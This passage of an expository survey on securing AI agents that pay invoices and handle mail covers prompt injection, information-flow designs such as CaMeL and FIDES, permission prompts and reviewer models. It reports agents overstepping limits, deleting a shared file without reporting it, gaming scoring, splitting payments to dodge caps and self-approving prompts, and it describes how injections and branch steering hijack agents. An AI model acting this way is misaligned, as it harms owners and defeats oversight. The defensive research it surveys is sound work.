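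This is an ordinary software bug. The agent's developer can fix it by requiring a secret from every program that connects and rejecting requests from unknown websites, and these checks work the same way each time. The comparison with a hardened and updated browser fits this part of an agent well. But the owner has to install the fix, and each new way of connecting to the agent needs the same protection.

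### Overreach without an attacker

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

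In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a cache of reusable files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A person who gave an agent access to their whole disk for the same task could lose files in the same way.

Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan also tested in November, cheated in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal. These rates come from scenarios written to reveal cheating, so they don't predict how often an agent would misbehave while paying bills. But the choice of model makes a large difference, which is a problem for a permission system that treats all agents as one kind of program.

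Agents also overreach outside test environments. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online during a 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Muncaster (2026) writes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that those actions affected "real people and organizations".

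Filtering out hostile text does not stop an agent from getting around its owner's limits on its own. Suppose an owner sets a limit of €3,000 per payment and an invoice comes to €3,050. An agent trying to finish the task could split the invoice into two smaller payments.

### People and browsers get fooled too

The best reply to these objections is that nobody expects people or browsers to resist every attack either. Criminals trick office workers into paying forged invoices, and attackers exploit browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite several studies in which people failed to notice security warnings or to act on them. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, refusing to trust it could leave the owner worse off.

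This is a strong argument when it comes to lies. An agent can compare every account number with the contract without getting tired or rushing, so it may well catch more forgeries than its owner would. A fair test would be to give office workers and agents the same tools and the same mix of genuine and forged invoices, then count each group's wrong payments.

The comparison between an agent and a human clerk is weaker for injected instructions. An agent can read white text on a white background that a person wouldn't see, and a clerk who read a line in an invoice asking for last year's contracts would probably find it strange. A message that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but copies of a model are much more alike. An injection that works on one copy could work on thousands before anybody notices, so agents with the same average error rate as clerks would not carry the same risk.

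The comparison with browsers is also weaker because an agentic browser has all the flaws of an ordinary browser as well as new ones. Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to send the agent to a page that attacks the browser itself.

### What would settle the question

Measuring p, the chance that a hostile message hijacks the agent, could settle much of this dispute. Suppose an owner expects a thousand hostile messages a year and would accept a 1% yearly chance of a hijacking. Then p must be no more than about 1 in 100,000. To show this at 95% confidence, testers would need around 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. Gray Swan's contest drew many times more attempts than that in twelve days, so that much testing is feasible. But the lowest success rate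 in the contest was 0.3%, about 300 times the target, though the contest was not limited to injections.

The attempts would have to differ from one another, and the testers would need to practise on the agent first, as real attackers can. They should also attack the whole agent, with its mail, files and payment tools, because Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in one environment but not in another. Testers would need to repeat the test for each new model.

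It would also help to know how hard it is to find a working injection, since browser exploits are usually too valuable to use for petty theft. The comparison with browsers would largely hold if experts needed months to find a new injection against a current agent and the developer could then permanently block it and its variations, but it would fail if someone could find another in an afternoon after each update, however low the published rates were.

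## Can rules outside the model limit the harm?

Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection, but it is still too high to ignore. The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and give the part of the agent they reach very little authority. Chromium's engineers did this with the browser's rendering engine, which produces a finished image, but the part of an agent that reads a stranger's message has to pass on more than an image.

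The proposals differ in what they control. Google limits the websites that Chrome's agent may use. CaMeL and its successors limit what untrusted data may influence. Other proposals attach permissions to particular resources, such as one day in a calendar, or to effects, such as money spent.

### Chrome's origin sets and alignment critic

In Chrome's agent, a planning model reads web pages and proposes the next click or keystroke. Parker (2025) concedes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this planner is inherently vulnerable to injection. Google therefore put checks around it.

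One check limits the sites involved. For each task, a gating function sorts relevant origins into a read-only set R and a read-writable set W. The browser withholds content from all other origins, so the planner never sees an advertisement that an unrelated company placed in a frame. The agent may click and type only on sites in W. It can therefore carry data from site a to site b only if the pair belongs to

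F = {(a, b) : a ∈ R ∪ W and b ∈ W}

This is looser than the same-origin policy, because an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site has to enter them at a shop. It still stops a hijacked agent from posting the owner's data on an attacker's site outside W. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, so the agent can't hide stolen text in an address.

The invoice task shows how coarse the sets are. Ideally, the owner's webmail would be in R and the bank in W. But an agent searches a mailbox by typing in it and clicking on messages, so the mail site has to be in W too. The pair (mail, mail) is then in F, so the origin sets don't stop a hijacked agent from forwarding last year's contracts.

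It's also unclear how well the gating function can judge relevance. It never sees web content, so a page can't influence it directly. But the planner, which has read the page, proposes new sites. If an invoice lists an unfamiliar billing site for payment, the gating function has to decide whether the site belongs to the task without seeing the invoice. Criminals already register plausible addresses to fool people making the same decision. The first version was also simpler than the design because it tracked only W. That fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding, about two months later, that Chrome's agent could read a frame from another site.

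Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planner tries again, and it may return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic receives only metadata about the action, which protects it from hostile pages but also deprives it of evidence. A €2,400 payment to settle an invoice looks sensible whether the account belongs to the supplier or a criminal.

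The last barrier is the user's approval. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites and asks the user before the agent enters a bank's site. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" for permission before making a payment or sending a message. Google tests these defences with automated attacks but gives no success rates in the announcement.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planner altogether. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

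1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies it.

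An instruction hidden in an invoice can mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. The records are needed because an attacker could still change a value in the program, such as the address to which it sends a summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that particular message based on where its contents came from.

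The drawback is that the planner has to plan before it reads any of the data, so the program can handle a corrected invoice or a credit note in the mailbox only if the plan already provided for one.

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner read untrusted data when it has to, but restricts what it may do afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines x and y, the result takes the stricter label:

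T ⊔ U = U  
readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

So a summary of one document that Ann and Ben may read and another that only Ann may read is for Ann alone.

FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool by name without reading its contents. If the planner opens the variable, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted. Just before a tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules: a consequential action must come from trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

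As a middle way, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question and limit the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action.

These labels follow data that the agent copies, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block almost every outgoing call after the agent had read something private.

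Microsoft researchers later built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rules so that it can choose steps that comply. PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten chores, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. But the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it also marks any hidden instruction in it as trusted.

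### The invoice with labels

For the invoice task, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Label | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Trusted | Which tools the agent calls, and in what order |
| The message and the attached invoice | Untrusted; owner and supplier may read | The values that the plan asks for: amount, account number, due date |
| The contract, if the supplier drafted it | Untrusted until the owner endorses it; owner and supplier may read | The account number for comparison |
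| Contracts with other firms | Only the owner and the firm concerned may read | Nothing that the agent sends to anyone else |
| Whether the two account numbers match | Untrusted, but only yes or no | Whether the agent continues or stops |

The rules always allow searching the mailbox and reading files because these actions are not consequential. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward last year's contracts to an outside address, the planner never reads it. Even if it did, the system would block the email because the recipient isn't one of the contracts' permitted readers.

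The payment is harder because the planner decided to pay based on the owner's request, which is trusted, but the amount and account number came from the invoice. A strict policy stops the call to the bank until the owner confirms both values. A looser policy checks only that the decision to pay came from a trusted source, so it lets the payment through. The policies that Costa and colleagues used in their tests did not require a call's arguments to be trusted. Under such a policy, a forged invoice could supply the account number without breaking a rule. To guard against this, the owner needs the strict policy and has to confirm almost every invoice.

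*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that questions the user earlier, while it is planning the task. It asks for any security-critical values that neither the user nor an authorized source has established. The owner would enter the supplier's account number before the agent opened the invoice, perhaps copying it from an earlier payment. A forger would then have no chance to supply the number, but the owner would do some of the work.

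### Web pages that mix trusted and untrusted text

A tool called "search mail" does the same thing every time, but the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the page. The same command might complete a purchase or reply to an attacker's product review. The agent has to look at the page to find out which, and the page contains the attacker's text.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, a design later work calls CaMeL-CUA. The planner writes one program for the whole task, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The paper also identifies a weakness it calls branch steering, in which a fake button or similar visual cue sends the agent down a valid but harmful branch.

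Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found another weakness. CaMeL-CUA's program uses a model to locate buttons, and that model processes the whole page. The researchers planted text on a discussion site where the agent's task was to upvote a certain post. In four of five runs, the model returned the position of another post's downvote button and the agent clicked it, even though the program ran exactly as written.

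Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) replaces reviews, comments and other outside content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*). If the agent needs information from the hidden content, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. A message like "Session expired, log in at this address" doesn't fit any of these types, and free text reaches the agent only if the user approves it.

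Someone has to mark the untrusted regions. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules for each site they labelled by hand, and they suggest that site owners could write them. They also had a model infer the regions from the page's structure after removing the text, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence it. The model missed nothing on Reddit, but left some untrusted elements unmasked on Booking.com and GitLab, a site for software projects. When the researchers deliberately left one hostile element unmasked, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%.

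*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a system that needs no help from site owners. To decide whether a button belongs to the task, the system shows a model only the button and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. It then disables buttons that don't belong to the task, removes outside content that the task doesn't need, and makes the rest read-only. Attackers can still interfere if their text is among the enclosing elements and nothing before it marks it as outside content. This was true of about 0.1% of the paths examined on more than 1,500 popular sites.

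Secure-CUA combines masking with planning, but plans only one action at a time. Before reading anything hidden, the agent commits to a short program that specifies what it will ask and how it may use each answer. For example, the text of a customer review may fill the Description field of a form but can't change which field the agent fills, because the model that locates the field sees only the masked page and the system inserts the review afterwards. The agent writes a new program at every step, so it can adapt to unexpected pages.

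In the invoice task, Secure-CUA would let the agent copy an account number from the invoice, but would not let the invoice's contents change which bank the agent uses or which button it presses. But Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labelling rules by hand and tested only web applications. A local agent also works in desktop programs, which would need another way to mark the parts of a window that came from strangers.

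### One permission for the API and the screen

A local agent can often do the same thing in several ways. It might delete a calendar entry by clicking on it, by running a command, or by calling the calendar's API (an interface for other programs). The agent can easily bypass a rule that covers only one of these, even by accident.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, use the same permissions for APIs and web pages. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading October 2026 in a calendar. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read October includes 15 October. When the agent calls an API or uses a page, AC4A works out which resources N it needs for each action and subtracts the resources H₁, …, Hₙ that its permissions for that action cover. It allows the attempt only if nothing remains for any action:

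N \ (H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ) = ∅

An agent with read access to October can therefore look for a free afternoon but can't create one by deleting a meeting.

AC4A relies on the application's developer to state which resources each API call and page element exposes, and that description can be incomplete. If this week's calendar entry shows that a meeting repeats weekly, an agent without access to next week still learns about next week's meeting. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies show that the permissions can work, but they don't measure how many attacks the permissions would stop.

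Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, ask whether a rule on one interface still holds when the agent switches to another. Their example is an agent that may give someone read access to a software project. A check guards the dialog on the screen, but an equivalent command reaches the same data without passing the check. Their answer is that the rule holds only if someone has listed every route to the effect and put a check on each of them. They propose this procedure:

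1. An adapter translates the click, command or API call into a common description that includes the operation, resource, recipient and amount.
2. A policy judges that description without regard to the route, and the system issues a single-use ticket.
3. Just before the effect happens, a second check confirms that the request, the permission and the state of the application still match the ticket.
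4. The service returns a receipt. If the receipt goes missing, the system records the outcome as unknown, not as a failure.

A ticket works only on the route the system issued it for. If the agent prepares a payment through the bank's API and then switches to the website, it needs a new ticket, because the two may have different default settings. Each request also has an identifier that allows it to take effect only once, so an agent that loses its connection and retries the same request can't pay the invoice twice.

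Zhu and Wang ran 3,464 traces through a reference model with 60 routes. The system carried out 960 actions directly, carried out 192 after issuing new tickets, and refused 2,312. An independent checker accepted every trace. This is good evidence that the protocol is consistent, but the test included no live agent trying to complete a task or evade the rules.

The guarantee covers only the routes on the list. An agent that can write and run its own programs may create a new route, so this design also needs a sandbox that blocks every unlisted one.

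### From tools to effects

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that permissions should describe consequences instead of tools. Permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail or to whom, and a tool's behavior can change while its name stays the same. They propose giving each task a set of permitted effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend.

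For the invoice, the owner might let the agent read the supplier's messages and one contract, disclose payment details to the bank, and spend up to €3,000. This would also stop the agent from splitting a €3,050 invoice in two to get under a limit on each payment. A limit on the task requires

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ €3,000

where each p is a payment. The system reserves the money before making each one, so the second payment of €1,525 fails. The reservations also work when several agents share a task. Without them, two agents that may each make one purchase will make two.

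The proposal depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, which Wei and Xiong call effect contracts. A bank could write one for its payment API, but it's less clear who would write them for every button on every website. Wei and Xiong prove, for instance, that neither hand-offs between agents nor data can increase authority, but each proof has its own assumptions. They compared 55 recent systems with their model and found none that covered all of it. They have not yet measured how their model performs in a deployed system.

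### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Several of these papers report how often agents succeeded with and without the rules. The tests used simulated applications. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack, while WebArena and WASP use copies of real websites. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent without the rules.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Test | Source |
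|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 → 0 | Banking 98.8% → 52.5%; Slack 93.3% → 47.6%; office work 75.0% → 59.0%; travel 70.0% → 41.0% | AgentDojo | Costa and colleagues |
| PRUDENTIA | 14.6–61.1% → 0%, depending on model and site | 25.0–72.9% → 50.0–85.4%, under attack | WASP | Kolluri and colleagues |
| Prismata | 85.5% → 0.7% | 29.9% → 26.6% | WebArena | Villa and Tan |
| UCM | 17% → 0% | 100% → 100% | WASP with stronger attacks | Nikolić and colleagues |
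| CaMeL-CUA | One attack tried; it worked in 4 of 5 runs | 55.12% → 13.17% | WebArena | Choudhary and colleagues |
| Secure-CUA | Not measured | 55.12% → 53.55% | WebArena | Choudhary and colleagues |

The zeros mean something different from the best models' low injection rates, which describe only the attacks that testers tried. FIDES, PRUDENTIA and UCM block a whole class of attack by construction, however the attack is worded, so the tests mainly check that the developers built each system correctly. This guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the policy covers the harm in question. Choudhary and colleagues rely on the same reasoning for Secure-CUA, which they tested only on ordinary tasks.

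The number of tasks lost depends on how often an agent has to act on what it reads. Many of the banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES forbids. Paying an invoice is more like these tasks than like the WASP tests of PRUDENTIA, where the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it. The agent in those tests never needed the hidden text, and it completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent because injections no longer distracted it.

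Better models reduce the loss. The FIDES figures come from GPT-4o, which is now very old. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a simple planner that had to obey the same policies. Secure-CUA ran on models from 2026 and lost only 1.57 percentage points on average, although Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points on one site. Secure-CUA also took seven minutes per task, about three times as long as the undefended agent. UCM kept nearly all of its agents' ability on a broader set of GitLab tasks, but four of the 41 kinds of task needed the user's approval because they required free text from strangers.

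An undefended agent may also be an unfair baseline for these systems. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many real agents ask for permission before any consequential action. In AgentDojo, such an agent completed 24.3% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. For an owner who would otherwise insist on approving every action, the rules let the agent do more alone.

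### Harm within the rules

A correctly labelled statement can still be false. When Nikolić and colleagues looked for ways to attack UCM, they found that an answer could have the right type and still be wrong. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project. The agent can't see the project names, so it asks about each project, "Is this the right project?" If an attacker gets a false yes for their own project, the agent invites the colleague to that one instead. The forged invoice works the same way, because its label is correct but its contents are false.

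An attacker can also gain by making the agent do nothing. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain instructions for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. In the invoice task, the agent might then report that no payment is due, and the owner would not discover the error until a late fee was charged.

A seller can also manipulate an agent while staying within the rules. In a discussion recorded in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant asked what would stop a shop from steering an agent to a slightly overpriced product. Another proposed a fixed "outer envelope" of permitted sites and actions, and suggested that defences in the model might be enough for much of what remained inside it. The second participant was less worried about an overpriced sweater than about a shop that could read the customer's email. That is reasonable for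 one customer, but the first participant replied that a sales trick that works on one copy of an agent could work on all of them and become a business.

Some failures happen without an attacker. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The agent had used only trusted data, so the rules allowed the change.

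In these cases, rules can keep the contracts from leaving the computer and cap the payment at €3,000, but within those limits the result still depends on the model's judgment or the owner's. Wei and Xiong therefore go too far when they conclude that authorization, "not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI." Where a rule leaves the decision to the owner, the confirmation has to appear somewhere the agent can't reach because, as another participant in the W3C discussion observed, an agent can click "yes" when a website asks.

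## Can users set an agent's permissions well?

A payment limit, such as €3,000, protects an owner only if somebody has chosen a sensible amount. All three positions depend on choices like this. A browser-like agent asks its owner to confirm risky actions, a sandbox needs a list of folders and network addresses, and a delegation credential needs a scope.

There are four main ways to decide what an agent may do:

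- **Ask each time.** The agent stops before an action, and the owner allows or refuses it.
- **Grant in advance.** The owner sets a standing rule, such as letting the agent read one folder but never send mail.
- **Infer from the request.** Software works out that "pay the supplier's invoice" requires the mailbox, the contract and the bank. It may also use the owner's past decisions. With Sharma and Grossman's AC4A, the owner can review an inferred permission before it takes effect.
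- **Let a second model approve.** Another language model reviews the agent's actions in the owner's place.

### Prompts designed for apps and websites

Phone apps request some permissions at installation and others while running. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why neither approach suits agents. An agent's needs emerge during the task, so the developer can't list them at installation. Requests made while the app is running work if it needs only a few things, such as the phone's location. But an agent may need many pieces of data for one errand, and constant interruptions defeat the purpose of delegating it.

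An agent's requests are also harder to judge. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a developer has to work out both what a command would do and whether it belongs to the task. One person they interviewed approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

Prompts are also meant for a person to answer, but an agent that operates the screen can click "Allow" itself. If hostile text has taken over the agent, the attacker is in effect approving their own request. An agent with its own browser may avoid a prompt altogether. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, could open Gmail without the permission that ChatGPT otherwise required.

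### Approval fatigue

Software developers have the most experience with agents' permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds".

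These self-reports probably make the respondents sound more careful than they are. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to each step, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

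Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts. Fatigue explains why testers refused less often as the prompts accumulated, while low stakes don't. However, some of the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hurrying from the start.

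### Rules set in advance

Standing rules should spare people much of this work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions, went too far.

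| Permission method | Overreaching actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant decided every time | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant set four rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. For example, 74% of those prompted about reading private messages approved it, compared with 35% of participants who decided every action individually.

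It isn't clear why the first group approved more. The two groups also weren't fully comparable, because participants with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". The difference in blocking between rules and case-by-case decisions was statistically significant, but the difference between rules and the model was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The whole day was simulated, so mistakes cost nobody any money.

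A "Never" rule would have blocked every overreaching attempt to read private information without interfering with the assigned tasks, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose it. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of a permission system.

The consent setting for Windows' experimental agent accounts offers a similar choice, but the owner's choice for each agent applies to all six personal folders. If owners choose as Yan's participants did, most will select "ask every time". Windows will then ask them for access to all six folders even when the agent needs only one file, such as a contract.

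These broad permissions don't match what people say they want. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant an agent access if it was read-only, and 81.3% were more willing if the access had clear limits. Their refusals are as hard to fit to a task as the broad permissions are. For example, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but an agent would need that access to find an invoice in their mailbox.

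Technical users can write much narrower rules, but this takes skill. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that running them securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Developers would have to do most of this configuration before selling an agent to people without that knowledge.

### Predicting the owner's decisions

If people dislike both prompts and firm rules, software could learn their preferences. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions in areas such as health, travel and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

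Their prediction system combined two methods. One gave a language model the person's earlier answers, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The other used answers from people with similar preferences, as a shop recommends products that similar customers bought. The researchers trained and tested the system on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants, and kept the test questions out of the training data.

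The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only 25.9% of requests. Accuracy was 66.9% without the person's earlier answers and rose to 77.7% with their answers to one to four earlier queries.

To see what this means for an owner, suppose an agent asks for 100 pieces of data and the owner would make the same mix of decisions as the participants. The owner would grant about 69 requests and refuse 31. The full system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people would refuse, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would grant:

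Wrong grants: 30.7 × 0.152 ≈ 5  
Wrong refusals: 69.3 × 0.148 ≈ 10

| Method | Decisions left to the owner | The system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the owner's history and decides everything | 0 | About 15: 5 wrong grants and 10 wrong refusals |
| Has no history and decides everything | 0 | About 33: 9 wrong grants and 24 wrong refusals |
| Decides only when highly confident | About 74 | 1 or 2 |

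A system that granted every request would match the participants' decisions 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the prediction system did without their history. Overall accuracy is misleading here because such a system would share everything that people wanted to keep private. The number of wrong grants doesn't measure harm either, since five could all be harmless or one of them could include a passport scan.

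Some of the errors, though safe, would also interfere with paying bills. When participants were willing to share payment details, the system still refused 87.5% of the time.

The researchers also excluded answers from the prediction test if participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These made up 55.5% of answers on average, compared with 33.8% for "always" and 10.7% for "never". Like Yan's participants, these people often preferred to postpone the decision.

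A system that perfectly predicts a user's choices can still reproduce bad ones. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. No participant made the appropriate choice for every item. A system that learns from these choices could save its owner a lot of clicking, but it would also learn to share data that the owner wrongly thought a task needed.

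### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's alternative to prompts, called auto mode, uses a second model to judge the action itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Ordinary software allows some actions immediately, such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder.
2. For the rest, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so neither can persuade it directly.
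3. The model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about it at greater length before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, make it turn to the user.

In tests before launch, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Even a model whose only job is to check actions therefore has trouble inferring permission from a request.

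Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The later experiment with paid testers suggests that few people are that careful. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. The testers refused only six that the model would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

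Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have worked on different tasks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without a reviewer, so the agents' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result.

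The outcome also depends on what happens after the reviewer spots a problem. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code's reviewer instead blocks the action and makes the agent look for another way. Blocking avoids relying on a tired user, but it will sometimes stop an agent from doing what its owner wanted.

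Like the critic in Chrome, this reviewer couldn't tell whether the account number on an invoice was the supplier's or a criminal's. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees, so a strict reviewer would stop the payment. The owner would then have to check the number, as they would without a second model. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

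### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for giving users control over an agent's permissions. Between April and early June 2026, they found 30 candidates by following citations from influential papers. They dropped nine, for reasons such as applying the same policy to every user. For each remaining system, they recorded how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules.

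Twelve systems kept the user's effort low. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which give each rule a precise meaning. Twelve used deterministic enforcement, so permission decisions didn't depend on a model's judgment at runtime. No system fully achieved all three. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest, but AC4A lacked a concrete formal definition of its rules, and PRUDENTIA required too much effort from the user.

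Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is feasible, but the easiest ways to spare people effort are to let them write rules in ordinary language or to predict what they want. Both usually rely on a model to interpret the user. If the model's interpretation is wrong, deterministic enforcement will apply the wrong rule every time. Users also need a way to correct rules, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let them change or revoke permissions later.

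The researchers then tested five products in late May and early June 2026. They connected test accounts or shared a folder, gave the agents tasks under each available setting, and checked whether they could take the access away again. These were the main problems:

- **Claude:** With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking. Its log marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by removing access to the tool. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.
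- **Claude Cowork:** Users could not revoke access to a folder within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it. The only permanent remedies were the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.
- **Codex:** Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it off again at any time. But it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let it review file edits while personally approving emails.
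- **ChatGPT agent mode:** The researchers found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem, requiring approval for every action covered by a permission, with no way to grant it in advance.

An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who selects "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked. Cowork's folder access is more serious for a local agent, because permission given for one afternoon's work could still apply months later.

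Both companies have since updated their products. OpenAI released a new version of Codex's reviewer around the end of July. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in August, then announced on 22 October that most Claude apps would follow. Automatic approval in Claude is now publicly announced, so people can at least know about it.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six permission assistants in a test environment of the same name, using three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user. In these tests, user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could make the decisions less demanding. Permission fatigue affected how well the designs worked, and none was best in every situation. Testing many designs with simulated users is quick and doesn't require waiting for a company to release each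 one, but only a study with real owners can measure how soon people stop paying attention.

### What a good default would have to show

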